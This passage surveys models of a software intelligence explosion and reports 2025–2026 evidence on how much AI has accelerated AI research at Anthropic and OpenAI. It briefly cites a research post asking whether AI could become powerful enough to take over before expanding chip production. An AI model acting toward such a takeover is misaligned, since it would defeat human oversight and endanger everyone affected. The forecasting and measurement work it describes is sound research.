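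The warning might not last long. Developers can train a new model on the successful reasoning of an old one, so it reaches the same answer in fewer steps. If the compute needed per task fell threefold a year, the hundredfold reduction from 2,000 tokens to 20 would take just over four years. If it fell as fast as training compute does in MIRI's figures, the reduction would take 13 to 20 months. These rates are only a comparison, because they measure the compute needed to train a model to a given level, not to run it.

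Reliance on run-time compute also makes the chips that serve customers more valuable for research. In the example, a company that stopped serving customers could immediately multiply its AI workforce by five, but it would lose the revenue that helps pay for the chips.

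## 2023–2026: models of how automated AI research would change the speed

A company that reserved its best model for its own research could create the feedback loop that Good described in 1965. Under scaling, it would run many copies of a trained network as researchers, which would propose methods, write code, run experiments and train a successor to replace them on the same chips. This is closer to Shulman's account of ems working on brain emulation than to a seed AI, a single program that rewrites its own code.

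CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see today's use of AI in AI research as the start of a loop in which AI builds better AI, while others find it as mundane as replacing paper with spreadsheets. Since 2023, researchers have modeled the conditions under which this loop would accelerate.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip design, or chip production. The software loop can run fastest because a company can use a better program almost immediately but may wait years for a new factory. Most of the models therefore concern a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace on roughly fixed hardware.

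### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) covers hardware as well as software. In his model, the share of all cognitive tasks that AI can perform rises with effective compute, which grows when companies spend more on training, chips get cheaper, or researchers find better algorithms. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020, and counts it as automated only if there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it.

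In Davidson's model, AI that can do some tasks adds labour to research on software and chips, and to the economy that pays for them. Effective compute then grows faster, which lets AI take over more tasks. With this feedback, Davidson expected AI to go from 20% to full automation in about three years.

A simplified example shows where a figure like that could come from. Suppose full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. Suppose also that each year spending doubles, chips become 1.4 times as cost-effective and software becomes three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 8.4-fold a year, and crossing the gap takes 4.3 years. If AI's help raises the software gain to ninefold a year, crossing it takes 2.9 years. Since AI would help more as it automated more tasks, the answer would lie between the two. A gap of only a hundredfold would take half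 as long in each case, so the result depends heavily on the size of the gap, which nobody has measured.

Davidson also distinguished AI's abilities from their effect on the economy. In his growth model, unlimited cognitive labour would raise world output only about fourfold until people improved technology or built more physical equipment. His best guess was that a couple of doublings of world output would each take a third or a quarter as long as the one before, near Christiano's boundary between slow and fast takeoff. He thought there was a more than 20% chance that one doubling would take less than an eighth as long as the one before.

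### When progress speeds up

Eth and Davidson explain the software loop with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, those doublings take three months and four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last (2, 3, 4.5 and so on), the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, then about 1.1 months, and the total never passes eight months. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

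The general version uses an equation from the economics of innovation. Let *A* be the level of the software, measured by how much research the AIs can do on a given set of chips, and let *E* be the research labour at work:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *λ* measures the returns to parallel effort. If it is 0.7, twice as many researchers produce only 1.6 times as much, because they duplicate work or wait for each other. The other exponent, *β*, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

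Growth rate of *A* = *E*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*

This has the same form as Bostrom's equation, with *E*^*λ* as optimization power and *A*^*β* as recalcitrance, but *A* counts labour instead of intelligence.

While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on fixed hardware, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labour. *E* is then proportional to *A*, and for some constant *k*

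Growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

Growth accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if the returns to research, *r* = *λ*/*β*, exceed 1. Roughly, *r* is how many times the software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The table is based on Eth and Davidson's assumption that the first doubling after full automation takes one month.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 20 doublings (about a millionfold) |
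|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 10 months | 91 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 months | 20 months |
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 3.1 months | 4.2 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

The row for 1.39 uses *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, and the others set *λ* to 1. The first five doublings take four times as long with *r* = 0.7 as with *r* = 3, and the first twenty take about 400 times as long. A feedback loop that eventually slows could therefore still produce remarkable progress within a year. Eth and Davidson compare a roughly thirtyfold gain in a year with the yearly progress of leading systems when they wrote, including the gains from extra hardware.

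All these cases are idealised, since *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches the limit of what the hardware allows, and nobody knows how far away that limit is.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved with how fast human research effort grew. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson cite a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on large problems, while jobs and degrees in computing grew by about 7% a year. The ratio is 4, though they advise treating this figure with particular caution.

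| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Epoch AI |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – | Epoch AI |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.6 | – | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | Epoch AI |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – | Epoch AI |
| AI software, while hardware grows | – | 1 to 4 | Eth and Davidson's judgement |
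| AI software, on fixed hardware | – | 0.5 to 2 | Eth and Davidson's judgement |

Most of the estimates are above 1, but the range in the last row, the one that matters for a software intelligence explosion, extends well below 1. A later analysis by Ho and Whitfill has central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI, as reported in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three also extend below 1.

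The data also measure slightly different quantities from those in the equation. Most track the compute required to train a system, but the number of AI researchers a company can deploy depends on the compute required to run one. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published authors as the research input, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas proved useful. Such errors could make the estimate of *r* too high or too low.

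A more systematic error comes from the rapid growth of compute throughout the period. If extra chips made some of the discoveries possible, some of the progress attributed to researchers couldn't have happened on fixed hardware. But most estimates omit gains from better tools and from training after the main run, and including these would raise *r*.

Ryan Greenblatt used another method and was similarly uncertain. He put the chance that a software intelligence explosion is feasible at roughly 50%, in the discussion of a post he wrote with Mallen on whether AI could become powerful enough to take over before it had greatly expanded chip production. His central assumptions favoured an explosion, but his more pessimistic ones did not.

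### If experiments need more chips

AI researchers need hardware to test their ideas. If a company has a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them may have to wait to run their experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, researchers and chips are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. At high values, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

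Suppose a company multiplies its research labour by a thousand but keeps the same chips, and that labour has a weight of 0.6 and compute 0.4. These weights follow Greenblatt's guess that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2.5-fold |
| 1 | 63-fold |
| 2 | 375-fold |
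| Unlimited | 600-fold |

If the elasticity is below 1, research output has a ceiling however many copies the company runs. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is 2.5 times the starting level, and progress must slow down because ideas keep getting harder to find while output barely rises. At an elasticity of exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but the returns to research effort fall to 0.6 of their original value. With *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, *r* falls from 1.39 to 0.83, so progress slows down instead of accelerating. If the elasticity is above 1, labour comes to dominate as the number of copies grows, and the original condition applies again.

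In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from data on companies' research compute and wages. Their baseline model makes the two strong substitutes. But a second model, which assumes that useful experiments must be about as large as the leading training runs, gives an elasticity of about zero. The same data therefore imply either almost no compute bottleneck or a nearly complete one, depending on how large experiments have to be.

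If researchers can learn what they need from a model of fixed size, a tenfold gain in software efficiency lets them run ten times as many experiments on the same chips. But if each experiment has to match the scale of the latest model, the gain doesn't help, because the company also uses it to train a more powerful model. An experiment that took a tenth of the company's chips for a month before the improvement still does so afterwards.

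Eth and Davidson reply that AI researchers could get more from each experiment by catching bugs before starting, choosing the most promising ideas, stopping a test once its result was clear, and predicting the behaviour of large models from small ones. Scaling laws already allow some such predictions. Work on prompts and on the software around a model also needs less compute than training does. Companies might reduce the bottleneck in these ways, but this doesn't show that the savings would keep pace with a workforce that doubles every month. Gundlach and colleagues found that most efficiency gains appear only at large scale, which suggests that the savings might not keep pace.

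*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds a similar bottleneck to the equation, from tasks that only people can do. Suppose people are still needed for a tenth of the tasks in AI research, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Research capacity then can't exceed 100 times what the same people could achieve alone, however many AIs do the rest. If the human share falls to a twentieth, the limit rises to 400 times. Sustained growth in research capacity can therefore be no faster than automation of the remaining tasks raises this limit. With the values of *λ* and *β* used above, each doubling of the software must cut the human share by at least 22% for progress to accelerate. An AI that became much cheaper to run but couldn't do any new tasks would not meet this condition.

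### The time per cycle

The growth equations treat research as a continuous process in which each improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, a company has to design and train a model before putting it to work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, examines the effect of this delay.

If the level of software, *A*, starts at 1 and grows according to d*A*/d*t* = *A*², it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each cycle instead lasts three months and adds *A*² at the end, *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after fifteen months, about 3.3 million. This growth is faster than any exponential, but *A* is finite on every date because only a finite number of cycles fit into any period.

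Ord proves that growth in such a model approaches a vertical asymptote only if two conditions hold. The cycles must shorten fast enough for their total length to stay finite, as with Good's redesigns, and ability must rise without limit over the cycles. The gain per cycle can shrink, if it shrinks slowly enough, but large gains can't compensate for cycles that stop getting shorter.

The result also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite on a particular date. The standard equation, in which the growth rate is *k* × *A*^(*λ*−*β*), leaves this out because its faster-than-exponential growth always ends in an asymptote. Ord gives d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A* as an exception. Here *A* is an exponential of an exponential, so its growth rate keeps rising but *A* stays finite. This could happen if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose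 with the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from each other. Continuous models need a special equation to produce such growth, but models with cycles of fixed length produce it whenever the gain per cycle grows faster than *A*.

Ord thinks cycle times are very unlikely to fall arbitrarily close to zero. Companies can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but a better training method may take months and a successor to today's chip-making machines decades. He suggests that automation might first shorten the cycles, accelerating growth. Once the cycles could get no shorter, progress would settle into a fast exponential, then finally level off near some limit.

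Eth and Davidson proposed a way to shorten training. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of three to train its next model faster and the remaining factor of ten to make that model more powerful. It would have to do this for every new model, giving up some ability each time. Nobody has shown how far training can be shortened this way.

Observers could easily misjudge which kind of growth they were seeing. Ord points out that monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% looks explosive but leads to no asymptote if the pattern continues. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a delayed loop with a threshold of one, much like Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor. In that model, a loop that has just crossed the threshold may look like ordinary acceleration, and rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of crossing.

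### The paper of September 2026

Chan and colleagues brought these arguments to a much wider audience in a paper published on 28 September 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Davidson and Eth are also authors, so the paper partly restates their case with more support and is not an independent check on it.

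The paper claims that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. It defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. It treats such an explosion as possible on the existing evidence and urges governments to prepare, but gives no probability.

One estimate of the automated research workforce starts from OpenAI's capacity to generate text, estimated at about 10 trillion tokens a day. If a day of expert research takes 500,000 tokens, this equals 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives 2 million to 200 million. The estimate counts all the chips that OpenAI uses to run its models and leaves none for customers. It also assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computation for each task than today's systems, although the first ones might need far more.

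Their calculation of the speed-up averages Ho and Whitfill's results, which gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. It starts from the recent pace, with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start, so progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

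Olson's Axios article *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (2026) reported that a year of advances could occur in weeks in one of their scenarios. That is the pace at the end of the 17 months. Over the whole period, the nine doublings compress about 40 months of progress into 17. But the calculation leaves out any immediate gain from adding millions of researchers. If that gain shortened the first doubling to one month, as Eth and Davidson suppose, the nine doublings would take less than four months.

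The paper says the evidence on diminishing returns favours an explosion but comes from limited data and stylised models. It calls the evidence on compute mixed and says more data are needed to settle the question. Its evidence on tasks that resist automation is only indirect, and comes from a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the bottleneck. It has no direct evidence on whether long training runs would hold progress back. It also warns that economists tested these equations on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in question.

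Researchers outside this group disagree about the conclusion. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers, found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see more of what their systems can do, but they also have more incentive to believe in them.

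### Months, with days only at the end

The central cases in these models all take longer than the hours or days of Bostrom's fast takeoff. Davidson estimates about three years, Chan and colleagues calculate 17 months to reach a tenfold pace, and in the quickest row of the earlier table, software takes almost three months to improve a millionfold. All three are moderate takeoffs in Bostrom's sense. The times would probably be longer by his measure, because he counts from when a machine matches an ordinary adult, while the software models count from when AI can replace expert researchers.

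The equations produce doublings that take days only at the very end. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the tenth doubling would take 12 days, and if nothing intervened, software would reach infinity about seven weeks after the ninth. But a large training run can take three months or more, so this final stretch would end before a company could train one new model. A takeoff within days would require an *r* above 1, experiments that need few extra chips, and a way to make AI much more capable without long training runs.

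The models therefore give reason to expect years of AI progress in months if their conditions hold. They do not support the older expectation that a program would go from human level to superintelligence in an afternoon. A takeoff of months would still leave governments little time to respond, so Chan and colleagues want them to prepare for it. They propose that companies report how much of their research AI does and how long training and experiments delay that research. These reports would also supply the data that the estimates of *r* lack.

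## 2025–2026: how far AI has sped up AI research

By mid-2026 AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic, and by autumn staff who used the best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive. But METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. These figures can all be roughly right because they measure different things. AI can do much of the work without making researchers much more productive if people still have to do the slowest parts. Even if researchers become far more productive, AI may not improve much faster, because experiments need chips and training runs take months.

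### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. This does not necessarily mean that programmers, who now write only a fifth of the code, get five times as much done.

But coding is only part of research. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The coding then takes 4 hours and the rest still takes 60, so the project goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only about 1.7 times as fast. This is known as Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into it, with human review becoming the bottleneck as Claude writes more code.

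Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which covers more than code, found that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to a September post on the pace of AI development. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads. The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam points out that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks but completed none of them autonomously. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so any bias in their judgement affects the index. If people spent no time on the 26% and worked at their old speed on the rest, they would get through about 1.35 times as much (1 ÷ 0.74). The real gain could be smaller, because supervising takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with the other tasks.

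OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security (2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Naam notes that even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the length of task they could complete unaided 80% of the time was about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. METR's benchmark had put that length at three hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

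The gap suggests that everyday research is much messier than benchmark tasks, but it is weak evidence of how useful the agents are. If a researcher spends ten minutes correcting an agent that then does six hours of work, OpenAI's measure doesn't count the task as an unaided success, even though the researcher has saved most of a day.

Agents do best where a program can score the result. For example, Anthropic asks its models to speed up a piece of training code. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. It also cites a test of research decisions in which Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

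Open-ended research has gone less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. When one test was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar. Two papers are a very small sample, but they suggest the agents lacked research judgement more than programming skill.

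### How productive researchers have become

The best way to measure AI's effect on productivity would be to let people use it on a random selection of tasks and not on the rest. METR tried this with experienced programmers in early 2025 and found that AI slowed them down. When METR repeated the trial, people no longer wanted to work without AI, so the data were missing tasks on which programmers expected AI to help most, and probably the keenest users of AI as well. METR concluded that its new estimate of AI's benefit was probably too low.

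Most other evidence comes from asking people, and their answers depend on what they are asked. In a May 2026 survey of technical workers, METR distinguished the speed of work from its value. A researcher might use AI to make twenty charts in an hour instead of two days, but if they would never have made most of those charts by hand, AI has greatly sped up the work while adding little value. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the workers' reported gains as between 1.4-fold and twofold.

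Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures, reporting a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview in the spring. By October, users of the best internal model put the gain at about twelvefold in informal Slack polls, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and individual gains are not the same as company-wide gains, according to Infobae. METR had made similar criticisms of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

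Measuring output avoids the problem of self-reports but has other problems. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. In a July note, METR calculated that under standard economic models this implies that researchers' total output more than doubled, if a line of code is worth as much as before. For example, if coding used to take half of researchers' time, and output is proportional to the square root of code and to the square root of everything else, then eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the output (√8).

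This assumes that researchers can make good use of extra code. But if every project needs the same amount of code, as in the 100-hour project, completing 1.6 times as many projects produces only 1.6 times as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means that people have changed what they work on, or that AI writes longer or less valuable code. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributes.

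OpenAI's researchers now use AI heavily. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from the company in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, a rate of around $150,000 per working year. He guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending suggests that OpenAI considers the agents valuable, but it doesn't show how much research they add.

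Chips limit how much productivity gains speed up progress. If labour has a weight of 0.6 in research and compute 0.4, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, a 1.6-fold gain in productivity increases research output about 1.3-fold, a fourfold gain increases it 2.3-fold, and a twelvefold gain for everybody would increase it 4.4-fold. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast is well below 4.4-fold, so the polls probably overstate the productivity gain, or chips hold research back more than these weights imply.

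### How much faster AI is improving

In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast that year. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI.

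Published estimates of the overall speed-up rose quickly that autumn. The technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a factor of at least 1.5, and the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. In November METR estimated 1.9, but it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 after allowing for more than statistical error.

METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, Infobae reports. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's central estimate doesn't contradict Anthropic's September finding, but it puts AI's contribution close to a doubling. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatic acceleration attributable to AI, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. Ajeya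 Cotra of METR, who did not work on the report, thought from reading it that the company had already met the definition.

People outside Anthropic can't check most of this. The company had the right to remove confidential information from the report and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team disagreed on some points. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster too. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

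Sceptics, including employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, objected to the missing data or argued that Anthropic's spending on compute had grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute excludes the chips that companies use for experiments and for running agents, which may matter a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Some of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI may therefore depend on companies moving chips to AI agents, which they can't keep doing at that rate.

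METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

CSET warned that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Companies could publish some useful figures while revealing few technical secrets. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people, which should rise as AI takes over researchers' work.

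### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without starting an acceleration that continues by itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep getting faster if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure the strength of the feedback loop by multiplying three quantities:

1. The proportional increase in research effort when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
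2. The returns to research, *r*, which convert extra effort into more efficient software.
3. The number of index points that more efficient software adds.

The loop sustains an acceleration if the product is greater than 1. The researchers set *r* at 1 because software efficiency and the inputs to research have both been growing about threefold a year. Past models gained about 6.5 points each time training compute grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), and the researchers assume that software efficiency has the same effect. For the product to reach 1, one extra point must raise research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5). That extra effort makes software about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly one more point.

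To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume the earlier model did little for research productivity. For the later model, they use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), well short of 15%. On these figures, the strength of the loop is 0.56.

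They call this a rough calculation and think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. But how fast software efficiency grows is also uncertain, and they cite one estimate of tenfold a year for all stages of development. The table applies their formula to other values, with research effort still assumed to triple each year.

| Gain in research effort over the 16 points | Loop strength if software efficiency triples each year | Loop strength if it grows tenfold |
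|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the last combination exceeds 1, but it uses numbers that people have proposed. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, each of the last 4 points added about 19%, enough to sustain an acceleration even in the middle column. The researchers think the effect of each point has been rising. In METR's summary of the paper, two of them describe the calibration as very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

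A loop with a strength below 1 can still speed up progress considerably. If the supply of researchers and chips keeps growing steadily, a loop with a strength of 0.56 would eventually make software improve about 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI's help (1 ÷ (1 − 0.56)). So Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast as before even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

Naam is more sceptical. In September 2026 he calculated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2. With Cunningham and colleagues' other numbers, that strength implies that AI raised research effort by only about 30 to 60% over the 16 points, roughly as much as in the 100-hour example. AI would then eventually make software improve only 11 to 25% faster. METR's estimate of AI's contribution is considerably higher, though a sudden improvement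 in AI's usefulness could speed up progress for a time even if the loop were weak.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion* summarises Naam's reasons. OpenAI's models can automate only short pieces of research. Returns to research diminish, so each gain in ability should speed up research less than the last and require more compute and money. There was also no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating.

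Naam's point about short tasks is his weakest, because the loop depends on how much AI adds to research, whether or not it works alone. METR's report, published two months after his post, is evidence against his claim that progress was not accelerating. His case about diminishing returns is stronger. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. But an *r* of 1 already allows for this, since it means research effort must double each time software efficiency doubles. The loop would fall to Naam's range only if returns diminished faster than that, or if AI added much less to research than Anthropic's staff believe. Naam allows that he may be wrong, because forecasters have often underestimated AI.

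Even a loop that passes 1 might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some parts of research much more than others, which could produce a spurt that ends when the easy parts run out. For example, if software already uses its chips at 50% of capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency. They also think AI might accelerate first in areas where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming, and progress more slowly elsewhere. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a wider effect. He argues that AI research resembles the mathematics AI has recently become so good at, because persistence can turn up many easy gains in both.

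### Progress compared with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in 2025, describes automated AI research leading to superintelligence within a few years. According to Naam, leading systems in the scenario succeed 80% of the time on 11-hour tasks by July 2026. He compares this with 15 minutes in OpenAI's data, which is 44 times shorter, but acknowledges that the tasks are not directly comparable.

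The scenario was much closer to reality on benchmarks. Naam estimates a time horizon of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, using Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a gain of five index points doubles the horizon. Astra came out in September, so by this estimate AI reached the forecast level about two months late, though nobody has measured Astra's horizon directly.

Zvi instead compares the speed-up of research and judges METR's result to be several months ahead of the scenario. *AI 2040*, a related project, still describes *AI 2027* as roughly the future it expects, and says events are following that scenario more closely than anticipated. Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt that AI can already do research alone. It is weaker evidence against the scenario's timetable, because the 11-hour forecast is closer to what METR's benchmark measures than to OpenAI's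 record of everyday research.
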